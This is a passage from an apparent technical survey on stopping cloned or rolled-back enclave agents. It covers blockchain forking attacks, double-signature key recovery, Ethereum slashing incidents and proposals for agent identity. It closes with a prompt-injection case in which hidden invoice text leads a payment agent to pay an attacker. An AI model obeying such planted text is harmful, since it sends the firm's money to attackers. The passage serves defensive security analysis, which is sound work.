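The host can also try to clone the whole group. If it starts two sets of enclaves with the same code, each set can keep a consistent record, and the host can send A to one and B to the other. Briongos and colleagues note that some defences are open to this during setup. Somebody has to establish which group is real. ROTE leaves this to a trusted administrator, while Narrator uses a blockchain, which it needs only for setup.

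*Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, keeps the trusted part as small as possible. Ordinary cloud storage holds the full record, and a group of small enclaves, called endorsers, store only the latest entry. The group's public identifier is a hash of the original endorsers' public keys, so a second group would have a different identifier. To add an entry, a client needs signatures from a majority of the endorsers.

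Majorities prevent two histories because any two majorities overlap. With five endorsers, a majority is three, and any two groups of three share at least one member. Suppose A and B both try to add entry 13, and A collects three signatures. B also needs three, so at least one must come from an endorser that has already signed A's entry. That endorser refuses because its latest entry is now number 13, it accepts only number 14 next, and it has no command for going back.

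The system keeps running if two of the five endorsers crash. If three crash, it has to stop or give up its guarantee, because those three may have signed something newer than the remaining two did. Angel and colleagues therefore let the provider replace endorsers before too many fail. The old endorsers sign their final state and erase their signing keys. The new ones begin work only after receiving these signatures from a majority of the old group.

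A planned handover between two payment agents could work the same way, with A erasing its instance key before B becomes active. A crashed agent can't confirm that it has erased anything, so after a crash B would still have to wait for the lease to run out.

Angel and colleagues proved the safety of Nimble's core protocol with a program verifier. Requests took about 3 milliseconds with storage in memory, and writes took about 30 milliseconds with Microsoft's replicated cloud storage. Angel and colleagues exclude physical attacks, arguing that applications in cloud enclaves already accept that risk. An attacker with a stolen attestation key could therefore forge endorsers.

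Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) runs more inside the enclaves, including the whole protocol that keeps copies of a shared ledger in agreement. Several organisations govern the ledger together, and it can continue as long as a majority of the machines work. Angel and colleagues object to such designs because customers have to audit much more code.

A public blockchain can also be the registry. Then nobody has to trust a single operator or a chip maker, but each update is slow and costs a fee. Niu and colleagues report delays of several minutes on Ethereum and up to an hour on Bitcoin.

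| Guardian | What has to hold | Reported delay per update |
|---|---|---|
| TPM on one machine | The TPM resists rollback, and the agent never runs elsewhere | 97 ms |
| One trusted party | It is honest and never restores an old database | One database write |
| ROTE | The enclaves are sound, and an administrator set up the group correctly | 1 to 2 ms |
| Narrator | The enclaves are sound, and so was the blockchain during setup | 3 to 8 ms |
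| Nimble | The enclaves are sound, and a majority survives | About 3 to 30 ms |
| Public blockchain | Attackers lack the share of the network needed to rewrite it | Minutes to an hour |

An extra 30 milliseconds per payment would barely slow the payment agent, since its language model takes much longer to read an invoice. Waiting minutes for each payment would be awkward, but a blockchain could still record the rare occasions when a new instance takes over, while a faster system keeps the daily total.

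### Several instances on purpose

A firm may want three agents to handle its invoices at the end of the month. The registry can then keep three entries, each with its own instance key, lease and epoch number. A fourth instance has to wait until one of the leases ends.

Soriente, Karame and colleagues designed ReplicaTEE to let cloud companies add and remove SGX enclaves without asking the application's owner each time. The owner gives the application's secret to a provisioning service, which also runs in enclaves. This service decides when a new enclave gets the secret, whereas an ordinary key service would not limit how many enclaves get it. The provisioning service keeps its records in storage that tolerates some malicious machines.

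Three leases alone would raise the firm's daily limit to 300 dollars. The agents can keep it at 100 by sharing one running total of their spending. Suppose the total is 40 dollars, and two agents each try to pay 50. Both ask the registry to replace 40 with 90. The registry accepts the request that arrives first and refuses the other, because the total is no longer 40. The second agent reads the new total of 90 and refuses its invoice. The firm can instead give each agent a fixed share, such as 30, 30 and 40 dollars. The agents then don't need to coordinate, but none of them can pay a 50-dollar invoice.

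### Enclaves that already have a blockchain

Blockchain platforms that use enclaves have a shared ledger from the start, so they might seem safe from forking. In December 2024, Wilde, Gruel and colleagues published their study of 29 such platforms, which includes working attacks on Phala, Secret Network and Ten. Four kinds of defence are open to these platforms:

- The enclave can keep no state. If its answer depends only on the request, every clone gives the same answer.
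- It can use an instance key that it never saves, as Twilight's relays do.
- It can work for a fixed group of clients who compare what they have received. Briongos and colleagues point out that the clients then have to trust one another.
- It can tie each change of state to the ledger, which rejects a change based on an old block.

Tying an enclave to a ledger prevents rollback more reliably than it prevents cloning. Another team had noted that rollback couldn't fork FastKitten, a design for running contracts in an enclave, but Wilde, Gruel and colleagues found a way to fork it by cloning. The attacks on Phala, Secret Network and Ten all left the ledger intact and used something the ledger didn't control.

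Phala's ledger orders changes to a contract, but an enclave answers queries about the contract directly, so a clone cut off from the network could keep returning the old value. Phala's enclaves send regular heartbeats to the network, but *Forking TEE-based Blockchains in the Wild* explains that only special nodes called gatekeepers check them. An enclave doesn't detect that it has stopped hearing from the others.

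The attack on Secret Network also targeted reads, but it cloned a contract, not an enclave. Every contract has its own address, and two contracts can have the same code. A client encrypts its query together with the hash of the code, but sends the address unencrypted. Suppose a contract's counter has risen from 5 to 6, while a copy at another address still has 5. An attacker who intercepts the query can change the address to the copy's, and the client gets the answer 5, because the encrypted query doesn't specify which of the two contracts it was meant for. The payment agent could have the same problem if the bank's messages named only the credential, so they should also contain the instance's public key or the epoch number.

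An earlier study, *SGXonerated*, had used Secret Network's weak protection of its state to reveal individual account balances and transfer amounts. Its researchers helped the developers mitigate the problem.

On Ten, the attacker chose one of the clones' random draws before any draw reached the ledger. The chosen draw referred to the current block, so the ledger would not reject it.

The researchers informed all three projects in July 2024. Phala replied publicly in April 2025 and rated the problem low severity. Phala's *Clarification on Worker Node Cloning Attacks* (2025) argues that a random nonce in each query prevents an operator from passing off an outdated response. The nonce only prevents the replay of old messages, and a clone can still sign a new message with the right nonce and an old value. Phala's stronger argument is that its standard software starts by checking whether the enclave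 is up to date, so the attack mainly threatens developers who don't use that software.

In May 2025, Phala added the block height (the number of the latest block the enclave has processed) to its signed answers. This protects a client from outdated answers only if the client compares the number with the current height and rejects answers that are too old.

Secret Network acknowledged the problem in April 2025 and was working on a fix. The researchers suggested tying each query to the contract's identifier and adding further measures against rollback. Ten acknowledged the attack within three weeks and said it would act. The proposed fix for Ten is for the contract on Ethereum to keep a list of the enclaves' instance keys, much like the registry for the payment agent. The researchers' page lists no released fix for either project.

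Newer designs still tend to deal with rollback first. *ODYSSEY* (2026), a confidential blockchain design, discusses the cloning attacks, mentions that CCF has a software defence against them, and leaves its own defence to future work. In *HarborMaster*, Mishra, Thomas and colleagues detect rollback in groups of enclaves by looking for contradictions between cause and effect, without slowing normal operation. If the bank has received order number 12, for example, an agent whose records end at order 9 must have lost part of its history. A clone that starts from the latest state and never contacts the others might not produce such a contradiction.

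## Detecting and penalising duplicates

A registry that grants leases has to be reachable whenever the agent acts. Other schemes avoid this requirement by allowing copies but ensuring that two copies produce contradictory messages once both have acted. Anyone who sees both messages can detect the duplicate, and in some schemes can also learn the key's owner or the key itself.

### Counting signatures

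WebAuthn is the web standard for logging in with a key pair instead of a password. An authenticator, such as a USB security key or a phone, holds the private key, and the website stores the public key. According to W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), authenticators should keep a signature counter, increase it with every login and include it in the signed message. The website stores the last value and checks that the next one is higher.

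Suppose a thief copies a security key whose counter stands at 40 and returns it to its owner:

1. The thief logs in with the copy, which sends the value 41. The website stores 41.
2. The owner logs in with the original, which also counts from 40 to 41.
3. The new value is no higher than the stored one, so the website knows that something is wrong.

The owner's login triggers the alarm, after the thief has already been in the account. W3C notes that a mismatch doesn't show which copy acted, and calls it "a signal, but not proof" of cloning. The authenticator may instead be faulty, or the website may have processed two logins in the wrong order.

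The check can also miss a clone. Many security keys use a single counter for all websites, so the values each website receives have gaps. If the last value the bank received was 40 and the owner then logs in to other websites ten times, the counter reaches 50. A thief who has extracted the private key can sign any value, so they can log in at the bank with 45. The owner's next login there sends 51, which the bank accepts because it is higher than 45, so the clone goes undetected.

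Adam Langley, a contributor to the standard, explains in ImperialViolet's *Signature counters* (2023) why refusing the suspicious login achieves little. The thief can raise the counter and try again. An honest user who mistakes the refusal for a glitch will also try again, which raises the counter too. A website would have to lock the account and investigate instead. Every website Langley had seen check the counter treated a mismatch as a temporary error, and he had never heard of a counter detecting an attack.

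Passkeys have since made the check largely obsolete. A passkey is a WebAuthn credential, and companies such as Apple and Google copy passkeys between a user's devices. These devices would have to share one counter value, so synchronised passkeys leave it at zero, and the website skips the check. Chua (2025), in *Passkey has a theft detection feature*, calls the synchronisation difficulty "a lazy excuse" and proposes a tolerant check that raises an alarm only if a value lags by more than three. But if a thief and the owner log in about equally often, neither copy lags that far, so the tolerant check misses this clone as well.

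WebAuthn has a flag that shows whether an authenticator may copy a credential to other devices. A website that wants a key to stay on one device can refuse credentials with this flag set, much as the bank can refuse reports from migratable virtual machines. This check works only if the authenticator sets the flag correctly.

### What two signatures can reveal

A counter does not penalise the person who made the copy. Some signature schemes add a penalty by setting the numbers in each signature so that two signatures together reveal a secret.

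Suppose a signer divides its work into numbered slots and may sign one message per slot. Its private key is a number k. For each slot, it computes a second number r from another secret and the slot number, so every copy of the signer arrives at the same r. It hashes the message to get a number c, called the challenge, and publishes

t = k + c·r mod 101

where "mod 101" means keeping the remainder after division by 101. Let k = 42 and r = 17. Two clones sign different messages for the same slot, with challenges 3 and 5:

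- The first clone publishes 42 + 3·17 = 93.
- The second publishes 42 + 5·17 = 127, which leaves 26.

The value 93 alone doesn't reveal k, because every possible k has some r that would produce it. With both values, anyone can compute

r = (26 − 93) / (5 − 3) = −67 / 2 = 34 / 2 = 17

k = 93 − 3·17 = 42

since −67 and 34 leave the same remainder. The signatures are two points on a straight line, and k is where the line meets the axis.

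Real schemes use far larger numbers than this simplified example, and recipients must be able to check t without knowing k. They must also be able to check that r belongs to the slot, because a dishonest signer could otherwise pick a new r for the second message and reveal nothing. In Babylon, a system for staking Bitcoin, signers therefore commit to one random value for each block height. Zellic's *Finality provider* explains that signing two blocks at the same height then exposes the private key. This is essentially the same calculation that recovered the ECDSA key from two copies of a snapshot, but Babylon's designers made it possible on purpose.

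### A limited number of uses

The same algebra can identify a cheat without revealing the private key. Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues (2006), in *How to Win the Clone Wars*, wanted to let someone prove that they have a licence without saying who they are, while preventing a million people from sharing one licence. Each user gets a dispenser that yields n tokens per time period:

1. The issuer signs the user's private key and a secret seed without learning either.
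2. For each use, the user computes a serial number S and a second value F from the seed, the period and the number of the use. Both look random to anybody without the seed.
3. The verifier sends a random number R, and the user answers with S and a tag E = P·F^R, where P is the user's public key.
4. The user proves that S and E are correct and that the number of the use is within the limit. This proof is zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing else.

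There are only n serial numbers per period, so anyone who uses the credential n + 1 times must repeat one. The verifiers then have two tags, E and E′, made with different random numbers R and R′, and can compute

F = (E / E′)^(1/(R − R′))

P = E / F^R

This uses the same straight-line method, with the numbers in the exponents. Exceeding the limit reveals the user's public key and therefore the owner, while users who keep to the limit stay anonymous. For one use per period, the user must perform 13 exponentiations, the operation that takes the most computation in this kind of cryptography. An earlier scheme needed at least 1,417 at the lowest security setting that Camenisch and colleagues consider.

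The scheme limits the number of uses, not the number of copies. Two people who share a licence for ten uses can avoid detection if one takes the first five serial numbers and the other takes the rest. Two clones of an enclave can't split the numbers this way if their code always starts with the first one, because both will have used that number once each has acted.

Honest users can trigger duplicate detection by accident, for example when a sensor resets and loses its record of having sent a reading. Camenisch and colleagues therefore add glitch protection. Up to m repeats within a longer interval, such as a year, reveal only a pseudonym that links them, and the next repeat reveals the user's public key. Without this allowance, a host could expose an honest agent by restoring an old file or turning back its clock.

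### Signatures that destroy their own key

*Double-authentication-preventing signatures* (Poettering and Stebila, 2016) proposes the harsher penalty of revealing the key. The scheme is meant for certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' public keys. A government might order an authority to issue a second certificate for a website so that an agency can impersonate the site. In the scheme, every signature covers a subject, such as the website's name, and a message, such as its public key. If the authority signs two different messages for the same subject, anyone who has both signatures can recover its signing key. An agency that used the second certificate would therefore let its target recover the key and issue certificates too, and the authority could use this to argue against the order.

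This construction relies on factoring instead of a straight line. The private key is a pair of large primes, and the public key includes their product. Two square roots of the same number, modulo that product, can reveal the primes. For example, if the product is 77, both 2² and 9² leave a remainder of 4 when divided by it, and the difference 9 − 2 = 7 is one of the prime factors. Signatures for the same subject use roots of the same numbers, and the message determines which roots the signer publishes. With 1,024-bit keys, a signature was about 20 kilobytes long and took about 0.3 seconds to make.

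No court or committee has to decide on the penalty, and no one can reverse it. Poettering and Stebila note that an honest signer may have to keep a list of the subjects it has signed. If a host rolls back that list, an honest agent can destroy its own key.

### Ethereum validators

Ethereum penalises duplicates financially. Its validators propose blocks and vote on them, and each must deposit at least 32 ether (ETH). They vote once in each 6.4-minute round of 32 slots. If a validator commits an offence, the network removes it and takes part of its deposit, which is called slashing. Lido's *Slashing Prevention* lists two offences. One is signing two different messages for the same slot, which easily happens if an operator runs the same key on two machines. The other is casting a vote whose start and end points enclose those of an earlier vote, which requires a software bug.

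The evidence is the two signed messages. According to eth2book's *Part 3*, a validator that includes them in a block earns a reward, so validators have a reason to look for contradictions.

A slashed validator with 32 ETH now typically loses about 0.3 ETH. A further penalty rises with the number of other validators slashed around the same time and can take the whole deposit. A coordinated attack therefore costs far more per validator than one operator's mistake.

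Most slashings are unintentional and happen when two programs use the same key, according to Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking*. Operators therefore use software that refuses to sign contradictory messages. Sigma Prime's *Slashing Protection* describes how Lighthouse, a widely used validator program, records every block and vote it signs in a database and checks that database before signing anything new. Lighthouse also locks the database, so a second copy using the same files won't start. But a copy on another machine has its own database, and neither database contains the other copy's votes.

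An operator who moves a signing key must also move the history of messages signed with it. *EIP-3076* (Sproul, Saint-Leger and Ryan, 2020) defines a common file format for this history. In its example, a program's clock runs a day ahead, so the program has already voted in the next 225 rounds. A replacement without the history could vote in all of them again. A program can record every message it signs, or record only the latest ones and refuse to sign anything older. It should export its history only after it has stopped signing, so that the exported copy is not outdated.

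Lighthouse can also check for a duplicate when it starts. According to Sigma Prime's *Doppelganger Protection*, the validator waits two to three rounds, about 12 to 20 minutes, before voting, and shuts down if it detects votes signed with its own key. The missed votes cost about 0.00002 ETH, or four cents at a price of 2,000 dollars per ETH. CloneBuster makes a similar check using the processor's cache, but Lighthouse's check also works across machines. Lighthouse's check fails if the network loses the other copy's messages or a host withholds them. It also fails if two copies start at the same moment, because neither votes during the wait and both then begin voting.

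### Twenty validators slashed in a failover

On 11 October 2023, the operator Launchnodes lost the connection to its validators in one data centre. It ran them for Lido, a service that pools customers' ether. Lido's *Post Mortem* (2023) describes what followed:

1. At 15:45, Launchnodes decided to switch to a backup data centre. It detached storage from the original machines, expecting this to stop them from voting.
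2. It connected the backup machines to its existing signer, a separate program that held the keys. The signer's protection database was off, and nobody had blocked the original machines' access.
3. Both sets of machines became active and requested signatures for different votes.
4. By 15:53, the network had slashed two validators. Launchnodes shut everything down at 16:02, but the total had already reached 20.

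The initial penalties came to 20 ETH, because the rate was then 1 ETH per validator. Missed votes and rewards, including those of 2,562 other validators that Launchnodes switched off as a precaution, brought the projected loss to 28.677 ETH. Launchnodes paid 25.663 ETH in compensation the next day and promised to cover the rest.

The two data centres shared one signer, so the failure didn't require a second copy of the keys. Locking the keys in an enclave would not have helped if the enclave had signed whatever both sets of machines requested. A single history of signatures would have prevented the slashing, and Launchnodes switched on the database that keeps this history after the incident.

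Operators still run duplicate validators by mistake. In September 2025, Ankr started a parallel copy during maintenance, and the network slashed 39 validators, according to SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025). CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* put the loss for one validator that day at 0.3 ETH, about 1,300 dollars. These cases show that the network catches duplicates that vote, but not how well the penalty deters attackers, since the losses were accidental.

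### The payment agent

Suppose the firm now has accounts at five banks, all of which accept K. The agent numbers its orders and signs each number only once. The banks compare their records every night, and two different orders with the same number show that somebody has forked the agent. How much the firm loses depends on what the host does:

| What happens | When the banks notice | Possible loss that day |
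|---|---|---|
| The host keeps a sealed copy of K and never uses it | Never | Nothing |
| Two clones send different orders numbered 12 to the same bank | At once, so the bank refuses the second | 100 dollars |
| Five clones each pay 100 dollars through a different bank | That night | 500 dollars |
| Ten clones read a forged invoice, and the host forwards only the order from one that accepts it | Never | 100 dollars |
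| A thief extracts K and signs one order for 5,000 dollars with an unused number | When the real agent uses that number | 5,000 dollars |

The stored copy is silent, so no exchange of messages can rule it out. In the forged invoice case, the clones do act, but the host withholds every message that would contradict the one it sends. Requiring the agent to sign its rejections wouldn't help, because the host could withhold those too.

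How soon the banks compare records determines whether they prevent a loss or only discover it. A single bank can reject a repeated number immediately. Five banks could do the same with a shared database, but the database, like a registry, would have to be online for every payment. Comparing records at night costs less to run but leaves the firm exposed to losses for a day.

An honest agent can also repeat a number after a crash, unless it records each order before signing it. Resending an identical order is harmless, and Sproul and colleagues make the same exception for validators. A contradiction doesn't show which instance was the clone, so the banks should still treat it as a reason to suspend K and investigate.

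Making the second order reveal K would be a mistake. Anyone with both orders could then sign payments without being bound by the agent's limit, and the penalty would fall on the firm even though the host made the clone. The two orders could instead reveal a different key that controls only a deposit, but the host sees both orders before the banks do and could empty the deposit first. It is safer to have a third party hold the deposit and take it when someone presents two contradictory orders, as Ethereum does.

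The deposit has to come from whoever can start the clones. If the firm paid it, a hostile host could destroy the firm's money by starting a second instance. The deposit must also be large enough that the host expects to lose money by cloning. By using all five banks, the host can move 400 dollars more than a single agent could, and we assume its accomplices receive the payments. If the banks catch it nine times out of ten, a deposit of D dollars costs the host 0.9·D on average, so D has to exceed about 444 dollars. No deposit is large enough when the key opens the firm's documents, because a clone can read them without signing anything that the banks could compare.

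## What counts as one running AI agent

The payment agent has so far been one program with one key in one enclave, which makes it easy to count. Many agents are harder to count because their parts run on different machines and belong to different companies. A bank that wants to deal with a single agent has to decide which part to count.

### Which part the enclave holds

An agent has four main parts: the model, the memory, the credential, and the control loop, which is the ordinary code that calls the model and carries out its decisions. An attestation report covers only what is in the enclave, so its meaning depends on which parts the designer put there.

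| In the enclave | What the report identifies | What the report leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Key only | The signing program | Which agents send it requests, and how many |
| Key and loop | The code that decides when to sign | The model's weights, the memory and the number of copies |
| Key, loop and memory | The same code | The model's weights, what is in the memory and the number of copies |
| All four | The code, and the model if the code checks its hash | What is in the memory and the number of copies |

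*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes the key-only design, which the company Turnkey offers. The agent runs on an ordinary server and requests signatures from the enclave. Before signing, the enclave checks each request against rules such as a list of approved recipients, a maximum amount and a maximum rate. If the payment agent worked this way, ten copies of its loop would share one signer and one daily total, so together they could spend only 100 dollars a day. The signer couldn't detect whether one agent or ten had sent the requests. The host could also clone the signer, unless a counter or registry prevented it.

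Putting the model in the enclave as well requires a graphics processor with protected memory, such as Nvidia's H100. Forough and colleagues warn that protecting one component doesn't automatically protect the others. For example, a protected model can still receive altered documents from an unprotected database.

In *AI Identity* (2026), Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung distinguish four things people call an agent's identity. The model is the trained weights. The agent is a configuration of prompt, tools and credentials. The workload is one running process, and the delegated identity is the authority a person or company has granted. Two deployments of the same weights have the same model identity, and one agent configuration can run as thousands of workloads at once. To limit the number of running agents, the bank has to count workloads, and hashes of the weights or the prompt don't help with that.

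### A model behind an outside service

Suppose the payment agent's loop and key are in an enclave, and the loop sends each invoice to a model company. The attestation report identifies the loop. If the loop checks the company's TLS certificate, the bank can also conclude that the answers came from the company's servers, but it can't tell which weights produced them. The company could replace the model without changing the agent's measurement or key.

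Many agents instead run their loop on an ordinary server, where the host can invent the model's answers. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Web Proofs, in which a notary vouches for the record of an encrypted connection. The host can then prove that a particular answer came from the model service without revealing its access key. Calls with a proof typically took less than three times as long as direct calls.

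Grigor and colleagues assume that the host may suppress results or disclose them selectively, and they leave protection against this to future work. The host can therefore pick one genuine answer from several attempts and present it with a valid proof.

### Several agents in one enclave

Giving each agent its own confidential VM slows start-up and limits how many agents a server can run. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, measured a start-up time of about 18 seconds per VM and cite a limit of roughly 500 such VMs on one AMD server. Their system, Omega, puts many agents in a single confidential VM and separates them with privilege levels that SEV-SNP provides inside the VM. A small monitor runs at the highest level, the platform that manages agents at the next, and the agents at the lowest, each in its own sandbox.

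The agents here all run inside one VM, so they share its REPORT_ID and any sealing key that the hardware derives for the VM at a given privilege level. Omega's platform therefore measures each agent, along with the model and other components it depends on, and binds these hashes into an attested identity for that agent. The bank has to trust the processor and also trust Omega's code to keep the agents apart. Hashes can't distinguish two agents started from the same image with the same model, so the platform would have to give each agent its own key or number and include it in the evidence.

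If the bank released K to any software in a VM with Omega's measurement, every agent in the VM could qualify to receive it, so the policy also has to specify the payment agent's hash.

### An agent that starts sub-agents

An agent may start sub-agents to do parts of its task. If they run in the parent's enclave, one attestation report covers all of them, however many there are. If each has its own enclave, each has its own report, but the report doesn't show who started the sub-agent or on whose behalf it acts. Forough and colleagues list attestation for such chains of agents as an open problem.

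Signed delegation can link a sub-agent to the source of its authority. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a proposed set of protocols for agents, gives every agent an identity card that lists its permissions. A parent agent can issue a card to a sub-agent, but only with permissions the parent has. Anyone can trace the sub-agent's authority by checking the chain of signatures. Otsuka and colleagues note that OAuth handles a single delegation well, but that no deployed standard verifies a longer chain.

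This rule limits what each sub-agent may do, but not what they can do together. If the payment agent lets three sub-agents each spend 100 dollars a day, every card is valid because no sub-agent has more authority than its parent. As with three leases, the firm then needs a shared total or fixed shares to enforce its limit.

### The same weights and memory under a new key

Suppose the payment agent's machine fails, and the firm restarts the agent on another machine with the same model weights and saved conversation. The firm considers it the same agent because it still has its information about every supplier. But the new enclave generates a new key, so a bank that identifies agents by their keys won't recognise it.

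Attestation identifies the program and the new key but not the memory, which the program loads after launch. The program could hash the memory and put the result in the report data, and the bank would then know which saved state the agent started from. But the firm could start two agents from that state, each with its own key, and both reports would be correct. Both agents continue the old conversation, and nothing in the hardware makes one of them the real successor, so a registry has to choose one.

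### TEE_HEE

In October 2024, members of the AI company Nous Research and of Teleport, a team at Flashbots, launched an agent called TEE_HEE on the social network X. They wanted to show that no human was secretly writing its posts. A developer who knows an account's password can post in the agent's name, and promising to forget the password proves nothing, so the developers had the agent take control of the account from them.

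The agent ran in a confidential VM on Intel TDX, using dstack. It took over the account as follows:

1. The developers gave the program the address and password of an email account at Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts with no recovery options. The program checked that the account had none, generated a new password inside the enclave and changed the old one to it.
2. The program logged in to X with a browser running inside the enclave. It generated another password and changed the X account to that.
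3. It replaced the X account's email address with the Cock.li address, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
4. It obtained an OAuth token for the account, and from then on posted through X's programming interface every 30 minutes.

Step 3 is as important as the new password. Anyone with access to the linked email account or phone number could have reset the password, and a connected app or open session could have kept posting without the new password.

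The agent also had an Ethereum wallet, which was simpler to set up. The program generated the wallet's private key inside the enclave and never sent it out.

Immediately after resetting the password, the program requested an attestation report and put the name of the X account in the report data. The published code requests this report only after a successful reset, so a report with the right measurement and this account name is evidence that the program had taken over the account.

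Phala's *truth of AI Agent* explains how outsiders could check the measurement. One of the TDX run-time registers contained the hash of a configuration file, which specified the program's image by hash. The file also contained API keys and other secrets, so the developers couldn't publish it. They instead used a zero-knowledge proof to show that the hidden file had the measured hash and specified the right image. The proof covered only the line specifying the image, so an observer still had to read the program's code to find out what the hidden settings could change. Outsiders also couldn't fully reproduce the operating system image from source, though Phala, which makes dstack, said it was working on this.

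The language model ran outside the enclave. TEE_HEE called it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, and the team disclosed that they trusted OpenRouter to run the requests faithfully. The enclave could show that no developer had typed a post into X, but not that a model had written the text OpenRouter returned.

The credentials were to stay locked away for only seven days after launch. The program was then to print them to its debug log so that the administrator could recover the account or move it to another AI.

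### Did TEE_HEE have exclusive ownership?

Nous Research describes the result as "provably-exclusive ownership". The evidence for exclusive possession is good during the seven days, if the hardware was sound and the code worked as the team intended. Even then, X could suspend the account or reset its password, and Cock.li's administrators controlled the email account that could be used to reset it. The API keys in the configuration file came from outside, so whoever supplied them may have kept copies. That person couldn't post with a model service's key, but might have been able to cancel it and silence the agent.

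Exclusive possession ended by design after seven days, but the attestation report's signature remained valid. An account name, unlike a nonce, doesn't show when the report was made. Someone who checked the report a month later would have had to know the release date from the source code to tell that exclusive possession had ended.

Ensuring that only one copy runs is a separate problem. Anyone could start a second copy of the published program, but it would have needed access to the account, and the developers' old passwords no longer worked. X therefore served partly as a registry, because it accepts only one current password per account and had closed all other sessions. But if the agent saved its password or token to disk to survive a restart, a clone that could decrypt the disk would also have had access. Nous Research describes no check against such a clone.

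The claim that the agent has a single history is the weakest. X keeps one public sequence of posts, but that sequence doesn't show whether one memory produced them all. The operator could stop the VM at any time and, if the agent's memory was on disk, could also have rolled it back. Grigor and colleagues say the prototype demonstrated an agent backed by an enclave, but call it limited in scope.

### What identity proposals name

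Most companies are far from anything like this. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having identities of their own, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. Several proposals from 2026 would give each agent its own identity, but they attach it to different things:

| Proposal | What the identifier is tied to | After a key change | Ten copies of one agent |
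|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Trust Infrastructure | A public key | New identifier | One identifier if they share the key |
| InterSAGE | Developer, code package and deployment | Same identifier | Nothing in the identifier tells them apart |
| Agent Identity Registry | One or more enrolled hardware devices | Same identifier if another enrolled device vouches for the new one | One identifier if they use the same devices |

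None of them names an instance. (Readers who compare the originals should know that "AID" means a hash of a key in the first proposal, and a registry record in the third. In Grigor and colleagues' work it is a description of the agent's configuration.)

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) identify an agent by the hash of its public key. The agent's organisation signs a certificate for it, and may also list the approved model, tools and a hash of the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions. With each request, the agent sends a signed report of what it is running, and the receiving organisation compares the report with the approved list. The report comes from the agent's own host, so a dishonest host can send the approved values while running something else. An enclave could prevent this, but Nguyen and Husain haven't built hardware support.

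They tested the checks in a simulation with five language models and 14 kinds of attack. The average share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%, but they reasoned out some of the values behind these averages instead of running the trials. None of the 14 attacks involved a second copy of an agent with the same key. Such a copy would pass the checks, since it has the right certificate, model and prompt.

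InterSAGE's identity card links the developer, the code package, the operator who deployed the agent and the setting in which it runs. Different parties vouch for each part, so an attacker who takes over an operator's account can't pass off other code as the developer's. A central registry signs the card. When an agent changes its key, the registry revokes the old card and issues a new one with the same four parts. This suits an agent that restarts after a crash.

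Zou and colleagues allow the private key to be stored in a protected file, in the operating system's key store, or in an enclave. They state that the key never leaves its trust boundary in any of these cases. But the administrator of an ordinary server can copy a key file, so in that case the claim depends entirely on the administrator. The paper presents a design without performance tests or security proofs, so there's no evidence yet of how well it works in practice.

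### Do N identities need N devices?

Drake (2026) makes the strongest claim about the number of identities, stating in the draft *Agent Identity Registry System* that creating N identities requires N physical devices. The draft proposes a worldwide registry modelled on the one for internet domain names. An agent enrols with a security component such as a TPM or a USB security key. The registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate, computes a fingerprint from the device's public key, and refuses the device if another identity in the same namespace already has that fingerprint. The device stays tied to its identity permanently, even after the agent is retired.

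For physical devices in one namespace, the claim holds as long as the registrar is honest and nobody extracts a device's key. The draft itself permits several ways around it:

- An agent without any hardware can enrol at the lowest trust level. Drake suggests a starting limit of 20 enrolments an hour from one internet address, which still allows 480 a day.
- An agent can enrol with a virtual TPM, and a host can create as many of these as it likes. Drake concedes that they offer no protection against the hypervisor's operator, who is the main suspect in the payment agent's case.
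- One device can enrol in several namespaces, and anyone who owns a domain name can run a namespace. Registries are supposed to compare fingerprints, but a bank normally doesn't receive them and so can't make the comparison itself.

Under the draft's rules, an agent with a virtual TPM gets the trust level "virtual", and a cautious bank can refuse it. But in the section on existing software, Drake lists a VMware virtual TPM among the test identities with the level "sovereign", which the rules reserve for physical TPMs. This may be a slip in the list, but if it is a real misclassification, a bank that accepts only sovereign identities would also accept ones that a host can produce at will.

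Even if the claim always held, it would limit the number of identities, not the number of agents. The draft lets one identity have many devices, partly to provide extra capacity. An agent can give up this option by permanently locking its identity to one device, but any program on the machine with access to that device can still use it to sign. Drake treats malicious software that does this as out of scope. Ten payment agents on one server could therefore share one TPM and one valid identity.

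### NIST and the IETF

Official standards don't settle the question either. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, has published a concept paper on agent identity. The paper identifies five areas to work on but gives no guidance on implementation. In February 2026, NIST's AI centre, CAISI, began an initiative on standards for AI agents.

The IETF's most developed tools are for workloads in general. Its WIMSE working group deals with credentials for running software, and Nguyen and Husain's package uses token formats from that group. Otsuka and colleagues also discuss AIMS, a draft submitted to the group that combines existing standards into an architecture for agents. AIMS covers an agent's life from creation to retirement, but parts of its security section were still marked "to do" when they reviewed it in spring 2026.

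The registry proposal is an IETF draft. Anyone can submit one, so being on the IETF website doesn't make it a standard or mean the IETF endorses it. Drake submitted a version in April that was intended to become a standard, but the May version is labelled experimental.

### A copied agent without its key

Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies of it. Binding a credential to an enclave prevents copies outside that enclave from using the credential. Suppose a thief copies the payment agent's weights, prompt, code and entire conversation history, but not K. The thief can run an agent on a laptop that writes and decides just as the original does, but it can't pay invoices because the bank doesn't recognise its key. Starting the copied code in another genuine enclave doesn't help, since that enclave generates a key the firm hasn't registered.

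If the credential had been an ordinary API key in a settings file, the thief would have got it along with everything else. With hardware binding, a leak of the agent's software doesn't give access to the firm's bank account. The thief still has the firm's confidential data from the conversation history, and can study the copy to find out which forged invoices it accepts.

### A genuine agent that misuses its key

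Because of that last point, binding can't stop some attacks. Suppose an invoice contains hidden text saying that a supplier has changed its account number. The model acts on this text and proposes paying 90 dollars to the attacker. The amount is below the limit, so the code signs the payment. The measurement, the key and the signature are all correct, and there is only one agent.

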